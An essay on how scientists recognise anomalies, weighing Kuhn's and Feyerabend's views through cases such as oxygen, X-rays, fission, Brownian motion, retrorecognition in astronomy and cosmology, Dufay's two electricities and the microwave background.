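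Lavoisier still didn't know what the gas was. In April 1775 he read a paper to the Academy on the gas from red oxide of mercury, the same substance Priestley had used. When he heated the oxide with charcoal, he got fixed air (carbon dioxide), as with other metals. When he heated it alone, he was surprised to find that the gas had none of the properties of fixed air. Candles flared in it and animals could breathe it. Its weight was close to that of common air, and it shrank like common air when he added "a third of nitrous air". He concluded that metals take up "the air itself entire", and that this air comes out purer than it went in.

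Neither measurement could have helped him much. Oxygen is only about a tenth denser than air, and his rough figure was too imprecise to show the difference. If by "a third" he meant one measure of nitrous air (nitric oxide) to three of the gas, the test was even less sensitive than Priestley's, because common air would also use up all the nitric oxide and both gases would leave exactly 2.5 measures.

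By 1777, probably with another hint from Priestley, Lavoisier had concluded that oxygen was a distinct substance and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere. That year he also first publicly attacked the phlogiston theory. Kuhn thought that Lavoisier's early awareness of difficulties with that theory must have been a significant part of what let him see, in experiments like Priestley's, a gas that Priestley could not see. If so, the person who understood the gas best was the least committed to the ruling theory. This is awkward for the view that firm commitment helps scientists recognise anomalies, although it fits Kuhn's wider view that a theory's failure prepares the way for its successor.

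But Priestley and Scheele both found the gas's odd behaviour while working within the phlogiston theory, and Priestley had told Lavoisier about it. Lavoisier's doubts therefore did not expose it. His advantage was that he already wanted to know what metals take from the air, so once he realised that the gas was better than air, he could fit it into his theory.

### Whether Priestley discovered oxygen

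How much credit the old framework deserves depends partly on what counts as the discovery. Hudson, who thinks a discoverer needs only a good enough description and a demonstration, credits Priestley with discovering oxygen. As Schindler reports his argument, Priestley could describe the gas as a highly respirable constituent of common air that supports burning. He could also demonstrate it, since the gas was clearly not fixed air, which puts out flames and kills animals, and it gave better results than common air in the nitrous air test. Lavoisier's 1775 description of the gas as good common air did not identify oxygen, and he had not tested the gas as thoroughly.

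Schindler replies that one can accept all this and still agree with Kuhn that the discovery was incomplete, since the gas was not air short of phlogiston. He adds that Kuhn never wanted to settle who deserved to be called the discoverer. Schindler also sees little difficulty in saying that Priestley discovered that oxygen exists and Lavoisier discovered what it is.

Hudson's description may credit Priestley with more than the evidence supports. In his letter of 25 May 1775, Priestley ranked dephlogisticated air, common air and nitrous air in order of increasing phlogiston. On this view common air is a less pure state of the same material, and it is doubtful that he thought of the new gas as one constituent among others. Scheele thought air consisted of two fluids, so he arguably fits that part of the description better. Schindler's division is more useful for Kuhn's claim about anomalies.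 Priestley's expectations were good enough for him to notice that something was there, but he then explained it wrongly using his theory and was entirely satisfied with the explanation.

### X-rays and the habits of the laboratory

In November 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen was at Würzburg studying cathode rays, which appear when an electric discharge passes through a glass tube containing very little gas. Although he had shielded his apparatus, he noticed that a screen coated with barium platinocyanide, some distance away, glowed whenever the discharge was running. He dropped his original investigation and spent seven weeks studying the glow. He found that its cause travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and, unlike cathode rays, did not bend in a magnetic field. By the time he announced his results, he was convinced that the cause was something more like light. Kuhn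 would say only that X-rays emerged between 8 November and 28 December, because at the start Röntgen had nothing but a glowing screen and by the last week he was already exploring the properties of a new radiation.

Röntgen's expectation was precise in that it allowed only one result, a dark screen. But it required no calculation and hardly any theory beyond knowing how shielded tubes behave.

Kuhn pointed out that no theory ruled out X-rays. Physicists already accepted visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation, and could have accepted another kind as chemists accepted new elements, without surprise. Instead, the eminent British physicist Lord Kelvin at first declared X-rays an elaborate hoax. Kuhn attributed the shock to the discovery's consequences for existing work. Many European laboratories had cathode ray equipment, and some must have been producing X-rays for years without knowing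 it. Because experimenters had failed to control a relevant variable, they would now have to shield several familiar kinds of apparatus with lead and repeat investigations they had thought complete.

That convincingly explains why colleagues were upset once Röntgen had told them, but it does little to explain why he stopped to look at his screen. Schindler also points out that Kuhn refers here to the "paradigms" of Röntgen and his contemporaries, in the plural, although a paradigm is supposed to be what a whole field accepts. Kuhn himself says that neither Maxwell's electromagnetic theory nor the particle theory of cathode rays had won general acceptance. So the physicists who worked with cathode-ray tubes shared equipment and habits but no single theory of what was happening inside them, and Röntgen still recognised an anomaly. The case is therefore good evidence that instrumental expectations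 matter, but not that a field needs one dominant theory.

Kuhn also mentions two near misses. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow before Röntgen and, to his later chagrin, discovered nothing. The English physicist William Crookes found that his photographic plates had unaccountably fogged and, according to a story George Thomson told Kuhn, was close to the discovery. Both men had much the same training and equipment as Röntgen. If shared expectations were enough for recognising X-rays, one of them should have discovered them before Röntgen did.

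However, both men may have noticed the anomaly. Crookes knew that his plates were wrong, and the other man saw the glow. As far as Kuhn's brief remarks show, neither pursued the oddity until he knew what it was. Kuhn had argued that scientists who stop for every anomaly get little done, and that may well explain why a sensible physicist would pass over a glowing screen. The same training evidently led some physicists to pursue an anomaly and others to pass over it, so it cannot explain the difference.

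### The wrong elements

Uranium fission went unrecognized for much longer. When investigators began to bombard uranium with neutrons, they expected to produce heavy elements near uranium in the periodic table, because the nuclear reactions they knew changed an atom only slightly. They chose chemical tests for heavy elements, but some of the uranium atoms were splitting into much lighter ones, chiefly barium and krypton. Kuhn notes that nobody seems to have identified the krypton chemically until physicists understood the reaction well.

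The barium was harder to miss, although the usual procedure at first concealed it. The chemists were looking for tiny amounts of radioactive heavy elements, such as radium, that would not settle out of a solution by themselves. They therefore added ordinary barium, which behaves like radium and carries it out of solution, but the solution already contained barium they did not suspect was there. The procedure then revealed this barium, because the next step was to separate the radioactive product from the barium they had added, and they could not do it.

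Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported their result in January 1939, after various groups had worked on the reaction repeatedly for almost five years. They wrote that as chemists they should rename their products from radium, actinium and thorium to barium, lanthanum and cerium, but that as "nuclear chemists", with close ties to physics, they could not bring themselves to make a leap that would "contradict all previous experience of nuclear physics". They acknowledged that a series of strange accidents might have deceived them.

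Hahn and Strassmann's reluctance to conclude that the nucleus had split shows that holding firmly to an expectation can be reasonable. No one had seen a nucleus break in two, accepted physics ruled it out, and chemical mistakes were common enough. But they also had a precise expectation from chemistry, that radium and barium will separate if one follows the right steps. When the supposed radium would not separate from barium, their chemistry identified it as barium, and they could not dismiss the conflict with physics. Had they been less sure of their chemistry, they might have blamed the separation procedure for a good while longer.

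In the oxygen case, too, the standard procedure had concealed the novelty. Priestley uncovered it by testing the gas with a candle and a mouse and by adding more nitrous air. In both cases, scientists recognised the anomaly when a second well-understood procedure gave a result that did not fit the first. Neither case supports the simple idea that established procedure makes unexpected results easy to notice.

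### Successes without a record of failures

All these stories end in a discovery, which limits what anyone can infer from them. To learn whether exact shared expectations help people notice anomalies, one would compare how often people with and without such expectations notice an unforeseen effect when they meet one. Kuhn instead starts with anomalies that somebody noticed and looks back at what that person expected.

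Groups with exact expectations can make most of the recorded discoveries even if they are less likely to notice an anomaly. Suppose 1,000 research groups with exact expectations each met an unforeseen effect and 50 noticed it, while 100 groups with loose expectations each met one and 10 noticed. A historian would find 60 discoveries, 50 of them by groups with exact expectations, and might conclude that exactness helps. But those groups noticed only half as often (5% against 10%), and made more discoveries because they had more chances.

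In Kuhn's cases, the effect of shared expectations is hard to separate from the effect of having the apparatus. The people most likely to produce X-rays by accident were trained physicists with cathode ray tubes, and hardly anyone else could bombard uranium. The cases therefore support Kuhn's point that special apparatus leads to novelty. But they include no group that had the apparatus but lacked the expectations, so we can't tell how much the expectations added.

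Some failures to notice an anomaly come to light later. Once physicists knew about X-rays, they could work out who must have been producing them, and Kuhn inferred in the same way that several chemists of the early 1770s must have had enriched air in a vessel without realising it. Historians can identify these failures only because someone eventually made the discovery, so they cannot count effects that every laboratory has overlooked or blamed on a dirty flask.

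A few successes can still settle some questions, because one clear case is enough to refute a universal claim. The case of the investigator who saw the glow and let it go shows that trained expectations are not sufficient. Röntgen's case shows that someone can recognise an anomaly without a new theory to explain it, since he had none when he began. Detailed records can also show which expectation failed and when, as Priestley's dates do for his test.

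Such records are rare. Priestley thought that discoveries owe more to chance than to "any proper design, or pre-conceived theory", and that this would be obvious if famous investigators described their work in the order they did it. Kuhn likewise suspected that accidental discoveries are more common than the impersonal style of scientific reports suggests. Lavoisier's *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, his paper on the gas from mercury, shows how the evidence can disappear. The Academy was slow to print its memoirs, so he could revise the text before it came out in 1778. In the revised version, metals take up "the purest portion of the air", and he left out the result of the nitrous air test. If a French journal had not printed the earlier version in 1775, readers would have every reason to think that he had understood the gas from the start.

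## Anomalies recognised only after a rival theory appeared

Lavoisier's early doubts about phlogiston helped him understand a gas whose odd behaviour other chemists had found. Paul Feyerabend argued that an alternative to the ruling theory can also reveal new anomalies, because some facts that refute a theory stay hidden until someone develops a competing one. If he was right, a community with one dominant framework will overlook some of the best evidence against that framework. Kuhn, by contrast, thought dominance made such evidence easier to find.

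### Feyerabend's argument

Feyerabend and Kuhn were colleagues at Berkeley around 1960, and Feyerabend read *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in draft. His severe criticism caused a rift that lasted until 1983, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend*.

Philosophers usually pictured a test as a comparison between one theory and the facts. In *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), Feyerabend objected that this leaves out tests that only a second theory makes possible. He wanted scientists to work with several theories that all fit the known facts but contradict one another, and to experiment where their predictions differ. He also thought that a theory without competitors turns into dogma. Its supporters settle on one set of measuring methods and one vocabulary, explain away some awkward results with makeshift additions, and put the rest aside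 for later.

In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), Feyerabend accepted half of Kuhn's defence of normal science, agreeing that scientists should choose a promising theory and stick to it through considerable difficulties. He called this the principle of tenacity. It is reasonable because theories can be improved and experimental results can be misleading. Physicists took about 25 years, for example, to account for the disturbances in Dayton Miller's repetition of a famous experiment on the speed of light. A theory may also fail a test because a supporting science is immature. Copernicus's astronomy needed an account of how telescopes and eyes work, which nobody could expect to be developed at the same time as the astronomy itself.

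Feyerabend argued that awkward facts are not enough to remove a theory without a rival that makes the difficulties stand out and promises to solve them. He therefore added a principle of proliferation, under which scientists should keep inventing alternatives. He found support in Kuhn's own book, which said that a minor disturbance "can be seen, from another viewpoint, as a counterinstance", and that Copernicus's proposal itself deepened the crisis in the astronomy it came from. Kuhn also held that every framework has anomalies at all times, so Feyerabend asked why scientists should wait for a crisis before developing alternatives.

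Feyerabend doubted that single frameworks had ever dominated for long. Physicists in the mid-nineteenth century had at least three conflicting frameworks: mechanics, a theory of heat that did not mention atoms, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. He thought the conflicts between them brought down classical physics, and that progress came from the interplay of several views, each with tenacious supporters. People can therefore hold their expectations as firmly as Kuhn wanted without all holding the same ones.

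In *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, the philosopher Donald Gillies (2023) replies with the example of astronomy from about 1700 to 1900, when nearly all astronomers worked within Newton's mechanics. He points out that they could detect the small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus only because they had developed Newton's theory in such detail. They then used the theory to work out where an unknown planet might be, and found Neptune. Gillies qualifies this with a point from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that Clairaut proposed changing Newton's law before he eventually reconciled the moon's motion with it. Even so, astronomers did not need a rival theory to see that Uranus and Mercury were off course.

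Feyerabend can therefore claim only that *some* anomalies need a rival theory to be recognised. Gillies reports that the philosopher John Preston counted eleven times that Feyerabend used the example of Brownian motion, without ever giving its history in detail. Feyerabend borrowed the example from the physicist David Bohm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*.

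### Brownian motion and the second law

In 1828 the botanist Robert Brown described how tiny particles in water jiggle without ever coming to rest. About twenty years later, physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that no machine can keep running by taking heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turning it all into work. A ship cannot cross the ocean by cooling the seawater around it. Such a ship would conserve energy, so physicists call it a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, rather than the first kind, which creates energy out of nothing.

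A Brownian particle appears to be a machine of this kind. Water resists its motion, so it should slow down and stop. Since it keeps moving, something must be replacing the energy it loses. If the only source is the heat of the water, which has the same temperature throughout, the particle violates the second law. On the modern view, it does violate the law in its original strict form. Water molecules strike the particle unevenly from moment to moment, and the law is a statistical rule that is extremely reliable for large bodies but not for anything so small.

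Feyerabend argued that nobody could have shown this by studying the consequences of thermodynamics alone. An experimenter would have had to measure the particle's exact motion to work out its kinetic energy and the energy it used to overcome the water's resistance. She would also have had to measure the heat the water lost and show that it equalled the total of those two energies.

A rough calculation shows how difficult the heat measurement was. At 20 °C, a particle with a radius of 0.5 micrometres and the density of water has an average kinetic energy of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If all that energy came from a cube of water a hundredth of a millimetre across, the water would cool by about 1.5 trillionths of a degree. Sirtes and Oberheim's *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies* quotes the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, who wrote in 1912 that confirming such energy fluctuations by experiment was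 "totally hopeless" because heat measurements were too imprecise.

### Einstein's prediction

Albert Einstein found a way round both measurements in 1905. He assumed that heat is the motion of molecules and worked out how far a suspended particle should wander:

⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt, where D = kT / (6πηa)

Here x is the distance a particle has moved along one direction after time t, and the angle brackets mean an average over many particles. D measures how quickly the particles spread out. It increases with temperature, T, and decreases with the liquid's viscosity, η, and the particle's radius, a. Boltzmann's constant, k, links temperature to the energy of a single molecule.

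For the particle described above, kT is 4.05 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the viscosity of water is 0.0010 pascal seconds, so D is about 0.43 square micrometres per second. After 60 seconds the mean square displacement is 2 × 0.43 × 60, or about 51 square micrometres. Its square root, the typical displacement, is about 7 micrometres. After one second the typical displacement is just under one micrometre, close to the thousandth of a millimetre per second that Einstein quoted for a small particle in water in *Theoretical Atomism*.

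| Time between observations | Typical displacement | Apparent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.09 micrometres | 9.3 micrometres per second |
| 1 second | 0.93 micrometres | 0.93 micrometres per second |
| 60 seconds | 7.2 micrometres | 0.12 micrometres per second |

The table also shows why nobody could measure the particle's path well enough. The displacement grows with the square root of the time, so the apparent speed depends on how often the observer records the particle's position. Its real speed in any one direction is typically almost 3 millimetres per second, but the water's resistance stops this motion in about a twenty-millionth of a second, and new impacts send the particle in another direction. Someone who recorded its position once a second would underestimate its kinetic energy by a factor of about nine million. Einstein's formula requires only the particle's position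 at the start and end of each interval, so an experimenter can test it without knowing the real speed or measuring any heat.

Einstein wrote in his paper that if the predicted motion could be observed, classical thermodynamics would not hold exactly even for bodies visible under a microscope. He added that a failed prediction would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat. He later recalled that he had derived the motion without knowing that people had been observing it for decades.

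Between 1908 and 1911 the physicist Jean Perrin confirmed Einstein's predictions by plotting the positions of particles under a microscope. Sirtes and Oberheim stress that similar observations had been made before, but had lacked significance without Einstein's numbers. By 1913 supporters of both theories had gradually accepted Einstein's explanation. Even the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent of atoms, agreed that classical thermodynamics had only limited validity.

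Einstein's theory drew attention to an anomaly and also helped physicists identify its cause. Thermodynamics already gave a precise expectation, that a particle without an outside supply of energy should stop. Any lasting motion violated it, but physicists had difficulty deciding what to blame. Suppose they thought hidden currents in the water were 1,000 times as likely as a failure of the second law, and that such currents could produce any displacement up to 100 micrometres with equal probability. A result within 10 per cent of Einstein's 7.2 micrometres would then occur about 1.4 per cent of the time if currents were responsible, but almost always if Einstein was right. One such result would reduce the odds in favour of currents to about 14 to 1. A second, independent success with particles of another size would shift the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of Einstein's theory.

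### Whether a rival was necessary

Seventeen years before Einstein's paper, the French physicist Louis Gouy concluded that Brownian motion contradicts the second law of thermodynamics. He examined outside influences that might be driving the particles and found that the motion did not vary with them. He inferred that the particles were moving in a closed system, where they should have stopped.

Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, used this history against Feyerabend. He argued that the real scientific difficulty was justifying a correct and relevant description of the motion, which the observations alone did not supply. In his view, scientists did not need an alternative theory to justify a description that directly refuted thermodynamics, and those involved did not think they did. He accepted that a successful rival theory can further support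 such a description.

The philosopher S. G. Couvalis defended Feyerabend in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988). He argued that the second law of thermodynamics could not have been refuted until experiments confirmed remarkable predictions from a rival theory. Gouy could exclude only the influences he thought of, so the energy might have come from an unknown source. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy reached his conclusion before anyone knew of X-rays.

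This is a good objection to Gouy's argument, but it also applies to Perrin's experiments. An unknown source of energy was still possible in 1911, but it had become much less plausible because it would have had to produce motion that matched Einstein's formula for different times and particle sizes. The difference between Gouy's evidence and Perrin's is therefore one of degree, and it doesn't show that evidence gathered without a rival theory has no value.

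Sirtes and Oberheim also argue that Gouy did have a rival theory. He was a fervent atomist and used models like Maxwell's, though he did not mention atoms in the argument itself. They think that only his belief in atoms made him confident he had excluded every other explanation, and that if he convinced anyone, it was people who already shared that belief. Sigmund Exner's theory that heat or light set up small currents in the liquid was still the most widely accepted account of Brownian motion, and it was compatible with the second law. In 1904 the mathematician Henri Poincaré described Gouy's results in a lecture, but said that nothing yet proved that the principles of thermodynamics would not survive intact.

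As further evidence, Sirtes and Oberheim point out that sixty years passed between Brown's publication and Gouy's insight, which came only after Maxwell and Boltzmann had developed the kinetic theory of gases. The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because for about the first twenty of those years there was no second law for the particles to violate. By 1888 every competent physicist had heard of the kinetic theory, so there is no historical example of someone studying the problem without knowing of it. Gouy may have examined the problem because he believed in atoms, but an opponent could still follow his reasoning. Sirtes and Oberheim themselves accept that, because of his experiments, opponents of atoms had to treat Brownian motion as a possible refutation of their own theory.

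Feyerabend's premise that a direct measurement was impossible holds, at least for the instruments of the time. His stronger premise, that the conflict could not be recognised without a rival theory, is doubtful. Physicists recognised Brownian motion as a *possible* anomaly before Einstein made his prediction, but they lacked evidence strong enough to convince people who trusted the second law.

Sirtes and Oberheim claim that a single case of this kind is enough to refute Kuhn's account. One case would refute his statement that anomalies appear *only* against the background of the paradigm, but it can't show that communities with several frameworks generally find more anomalies than communities with one.

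Kuhn could also agree with much of Feyerabend's argument. *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* explains his view by roughly distinguishing unsolved anomalies from those that lead scientists to reject a theory. On this reading, an anomaly never leads to rejection unless an alternative exists. The established framework would let scientists notice the anomaly, but they would need a rival before treating it as decisive. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a single framework. If scientists need a rival eventually, they have a reason to let some colleagues develop one early, as the atomists did. The case for precise expectations is unaffected, since Einstein's success came from the sort of narrow prediction that Kuhn valued.

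### Five cases of retrorecognition

In *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), the physicist Alan Lightman and the astronomer Owen Gingerich offer a broader set of examples and describe a pattern they call retrorecognition. Scientists observe a fact that their framework doesn't explain, but they ignore it, accept it as given or assume it. People see the fact as an anomaly in the old framework only after someone proposes a new theory that gives a compelling explanation for it.

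Their clearest case comes from astronomy. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn normally drift eastwards against the stars, but they occasionally turn back for a while. In the second century Ptolemy explained this by placing each planet on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travelled round the earth on a larger circle. In this model, a planet appears to move backwards when it is on the inner part of its epicycle, nearest the earth.

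Astronomers had known since antiquity that the outer planets seem to move backwards only when they are opposite the sun in the sky. Nothing in Ptolemy's geometry requires this, because a planet opposite the sun could be anywhere on its epicycle. He had to set each planet's speed so that it reached its nearest point to the earth at every opposition. In Copernicus's system, published in 1543, the match follows from the arrangement of the orbits. An outer planet is opposite the sun when the earth passes between them, which is also when the planet is closest to the earth. It seems to move backwards then because the earth is moving faster and overtakes it.

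The makers of the fourteenth-century Alfonsine tables used this connection with the sun in their calculations. But according to Lightman and Gingerich, nobody, including Copernicus, remarked on how odd it was until Gemma Frisius, an astronomer of the next generation. He complained that Ptolemy had assumed the connection as a "fact-in-itself", whereas Copernicus's hypotheses made it a "reasoned fact".

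The other case that Lightman and Gingerich treat at length is the flatness of the universe. In the Big Bang model, gravity slows the expansion of the universe, and the balance between them is the ratio

Ω = gravitational energy / kinetic energy of expansion

The universe will eventually collapse if Ω is greater than 1 and expand for ever if it is less than 1. A universe with Ω exactly equal to 1 is flat, and stays so. Any difference from 1 grows with time, so a value near 1 today requires a much closer balance at the beginning. Lightman and Gingerich took the present value to be between 0.1 and 10, which meant that the two energies must originally have matched to within one part in 10⁵⁹. They compared this with finding a rock, thrown upwards from the earth, that is now far away and barely moving but has neither fallen back nor escaped. It must have been thrown at almost exactly the minimum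 speed for escape.

The physicist Robert Dicke raised the problem in 1969, but for years few cosmologists took it seriously. In 1981 Alan Guth proposed that the early universe went through a brief period of extremely rapid expansion, called inflation, which would have driven Ω close to 1 whatever its starting value. He still thought he needed an appendix to argue that the problem was real. The physicist Charles Misner said he had not considered the problem serious until inflation appeared, because he couldn't see how to work on it.

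This case gives Feyerabend less support than the planets do. Dicke identified the problem twelve years before the solution appeared, so the change in 1981 was that more people thought the problem worth their time. Inflation also added to the Big Bang model rather than competing with it, so cosmologists could have reached it by developing the framework they already had.

Lightman and Gingerich's remaining cases are the matching coasts of Africa and South America, organisms poorly adapted to their surroundings, and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Inertial mass is a body's resistance to changes in its motion, and gravitational mass determines the force of gravity on it. Because they are equal, all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum.

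| Fact | Older framework | Theory that explained it | Did it violate an expectation? | Earlier doubters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ω is close to 1 | Big Bang model without inflation | Inflation | No, the model allowed any value | Dicke |
| Outer planets are nearest when opposite the sun | Ptolemy's astronomy | Copernicus's astronomy | No, Ptolemy assumed it | None named |
| Atlantic coasts fit together | Fixed continents | Plate tectonics | No, coasts could have any shape | Humboldt, Snider-Pellegrini, Fisher, Wegener |
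| Some organisms are poorly adapted | Separate creation of each species | Natural selection | Yes | None named |
| Inertial and gravitational mass are equal | Newton's mechanics | General relativity | No, Newton assumed it | Newton |

### Coincidences and violated expectations

The table suggests a reply on Kuhn's behalf. Lightman and Gingerich count a fact as anomalous if it is unexpected and hard to explain within a framework, but four of their five facts violated no expectation. Ptolemy's astronomers expected Mars to be nearest at opposition, and it was. The four facts were unexplained coincidences, not anomalies in Kuhn's sense. Astronomers overlooked a coincidence for centuries, but they might still have noticed a failed prediction.

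It is also unclear that scientists were mistaken to treat these coincidences as accidents. Astronomers treat the nearly equal apparent sizes of the sun and moon as an accident, but if someone found a deep reason for the match, it would count as a retrorecognised anomaly. Lightman and Gingerich selected coincidences that later theories explained, and scientists at the time could not use those theories to tell which coincidences mattered.

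Whether a coincidence needs explaining depends on how improbable it is, and the old framework often gives no way to work that out. Ptolemy's theory, for example, did not imply that a planet was equally likely to be anywhere on its epicycle at opposition. If every position were equally likely, the chance that one of his three planets would be within 5 degrees of the point nearest Earth would be 1 in 36, and the chance for all three would be about 1 in 47,000.

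The astrophysicist Margaret Geller made the same objection to the flatness problem. She said it makes no sense to talk about the prior probability of the universe's properties, because there is only one universe. Lightman and Gingerich acknowledged in 1992 that not all cosmologists accepted the problem as legitimate. Its legitimacy remains open to dispute, because measuring Ω more exactly cannot show how probable its initial value was.

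Poor adaptation is the exception. Many naturalists before Darwin believed that a creator had fitted each species to its surroundings, so they should not have expected geese with webbed feet that rarely go near water, or useless eyes on blind cave animals. Lightman and Gingerich say these anomalies went unrecognised until Darwin proposed natural selection. Their evidence is thin, since they rely on Darwin's own examples, and he wrote that a believer in creation "must have occasionally felt surprise" at such animals. The expectation was also vague, because a naturalist could always suppose that the webbed feet had some unknown purpose. The case therefore fits Kuhn's view that imprecise expectations make anomalies hard to see.

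The reply preserves Kuhn's claim but narrows it considerably. A precise framework makes scientists quick to notice failed predictions, but it doesn't help them notice what is odd about facts they take for granted, and these facts can be among the best clues to a better theory. The reply also limits Kuhn's account of discovery. He says that discovery begins with the awareness of an anomaly, but Gemma Frisius saw what was odd about Ptolemy's planets only after Copernicus had explained it.

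Greater precision does not solve this problem. Newton hung two identical wooden boxes on threads 11 feet long, filled one with wood and put an equal weight of gold in the other, and watched them swing together for a long time. He repeated the test with seven other materials. In the late nineteenth century Loránd Eötvös showed that gravity accelerates different materials equally to within a few parts in a billion. Each improvement made the coincidence more remarkable, but it also counted as another success for Newton's theory, because the theory assumed that the two masses were equal.

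People may be able to notice a coincidence such as the equal fall of all bodies before a rival theory is complete. Newton was already puzzled by it, which is why he tested it so carefully with pendulums. In 1911, while still struggling to develop general relativity, Einstein complained that it had no place in the foundations of physics. He later built his new theory of gravity around it.

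## Discoveries made without a settled theory

Scientists have also recognised anomalies in fields where no theory had general support. Kuhn described one such case himself.

### The Leyden jar

In Kuhn's account in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, the Leyden jar came about when electricians of the fluid school, one of several competing schools at the time, tried to bottle electricity. They held a glass vial of water in one hand and touched the water to a conductor connected to an electrostatic generator. When they took the vial away and touched the water with the other hand, they got a severe shock.

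The fluid theory had suggested the vial, but the result seemed so strange because of a practical rule. Electricians had learned from the French experimenter Charles Dufay to place a body on an insulator before electrifying it, so that the electricity would not escape to the ground. A vial held by someone standing on the floor broke this rule, and Kuhn notes that the first attempts worked only because people held it that way. According to the usual account, one of them was Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who visited Pieter van Musschenbroek's laboratory in Leiden and did not know the rule. If so, he produced the effect without the expectation that let the experts see how odd it was.

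Kuhn called the discovery of the Leyden jar "theory-induced" and added that "not all theories are paradigm theories". He traced several of the anomalies that led to it to the failure of the competing theories. Yet four pages later he wrote that anomaly appears only against the background of the paradigm. He can't have meant this for mature sciences alone, because he lists an earlier awareness of anomaly among the features of *all* discoveries of new sorts of phenomena, including the jar. His account of the jar therefore implies that a field can have anomalies before it has a paradigm.

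### How Dufay found two electricities

Dufay's own research shows that when theory is weak, expectations can come from regularities found by experiment. The historian Friedrich Steinle calls this kind of work exploratory experimentation, in which the experimenter systematically varies the conditions to find regularities, without testing a theory. Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) describes it as typical of periods when no theory, or even no conceptual framework, is readily available. Beauchemin and Staley note that Richard Burian and Rose-Mary Sargent independently introduced the same term at about that time, and that much of the later discussion has aimed to contrast such work with theory-driven experiments.

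In the early 1730s people identified electricity by one effect, the attraction of small objects to a rubbed body. Several experimenters had also reported repulsion, but others thought a neighbouring body was really attracting the object away. Dufay changed the surroundings and found that the repulsion persisted. He could keep a scrap of gold leaf floating above an electrified glass tube.

He then tried to find out when bodies attract and when they repel. He varied their size, material and distance, what they rested on, and which other bodies were near. He also varied how strongly he electrified them and whether he did so by rubbing or by contact. Most of the results were confusing, but one rule held in a limited set of cases. An electrified body attracts an unelectrified one until it has passed some of its electricity to the other body, and then repels it.

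Dufay's breakthrough came when he brought a third electrified body up to the floating gold leaf. Glass repelled the leaf, but copal, a hard resin, attracted it. He had expected the copal to repel the leaf too, since both were electrified, and he wrote that the result disconcerted him prodigiously. After further trials showed that the effect depended on the material, he concluded that there are two electricities, one typical of glass and the other of resin, and that bodies with the same kind repel each other while bodies with different kinds attract.

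Dufay knew the theories of his day, which explained electricity by streams of fine matter, but he thought it pointless to look for causes before he had found the few simple rules behind the effects. His expectation about the copal came from his own recent trials. It was specific enough to be proved wrong, since it allowed only one direction of movement, but he did not hold it firmly. He gave up the old idea that electricity is a single thing because it did not fit his results.

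Steinle (2002), in *Challenging Established Concepts*, opens with a passage in which the immunologist Ludwik Fleck argues that experiments become better defined as a field matures, but then depend on a system of earlier experiments and decisions. Dufay's work illustrates the start of this process, as each regularity he found gave him something to expect from the next trial. Within a few years, textbooks presented the two electricities as a plain fact of experience. Every electrician had come to expect them, though electricians still disagreed about what electricity was.

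### Hacking's case for observation before theory

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued more generally in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that scientific research has no fixed starting point. It can begin with a theory, a hunch, a new device or an unexpected result. He regarded observation as a skill, and his chapter *Observation* describes the good experimenter as someone who sees the instructive quirks in the equipment.

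One of his examples is the astronomer William Herschel's work on radiant heat. Herschel was testing coloured glasses to protect his eyes while observing the sun through a telescope. American Scientist's *Herschel and the Puzzle of Infrared* quotes his remark that with some of them he "felt a sensation of heat, though I had but little light". Other glasses let through plenty of light but hardly any heat. He guessed that the colours differ in their power to heat and perhaps also in their power to illuminate, so one colour might be best for seeing and another for warming. If he knew which, he could choose a better filter.

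Herschel then built an instrument to measure the heating power of each colour in the spectrum. In 1800 he discovered infrared radiation when he found that a thermometer warmed more towards the red end and still warmed just beyond it, where he could see no light.

Herschel's first observation, unlike his measurements, did not test a hypothesis. It surprised him because brighter sunlight usually feels warmer, an everyday expectation that hardly amounts to a theory. In the seventeenth century, the Danish scholar Erasmus Bartholin was similarly surprised to see everything double through crystals of Icelandic calcite, because he had seen only single images through other transparent bodies. His explanation of the effect was wrong, and Christiaan Huygens and Isaac Newton later took up the problem.

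Critics of this argument say that no observation is free of theory, because the observer always assumes something. Hacking accepted that people need background assumptions and habits of mind to observe anything. But according to Saunders's (1985) review of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking thought that calling these full-blown theories stretches the word too far. A theory of perception is usefully different from whatever someone takes for granted when she says she can see a brown table.

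### The microwave background and a noise budget

In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, found that their antenna was picking up more radiation than they could explain. The excess was the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. Hacking used the case because Penzias and Wilson knew of no theory that predicted such radiation.

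Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of a resistor that would give off the same power. A noise budget is the sum of what each known source should contribute. Wilson (1978), in *The Cosmic Microwave Background Radiation*, allowed 2.3 K for the atmosphere and 1 K for the antenna walls and the ground, or 3.3 K in all. The first measurement gave about 7.5 K.

Earlier engineers at the same company had met the excess and passed over it. In 1959 a team measured 18.5 K for a complete receiving system, when it had hoped for less. The budget included 2 K for radiation from the ground, although an antenna of this shape picks up less than 0.05 K from there, so some of the excess was hidden in an overgenerous allowance. In 1961 Edward Ohm measured 22.2 K with the antenna that Penzias and Wilson later used, with an error of 2.2 K. His components added up to about 18.9 K, with an error of about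 3 K. If these errors are standard deviations, the excess of 3.3 K gives

z = 3.3 / √(2.2² + 3.0²) = 0.9

which is no reason for concern. Ohm assumed that the true value lay where the two ranges overlapped, between 20 and 21.9 K.

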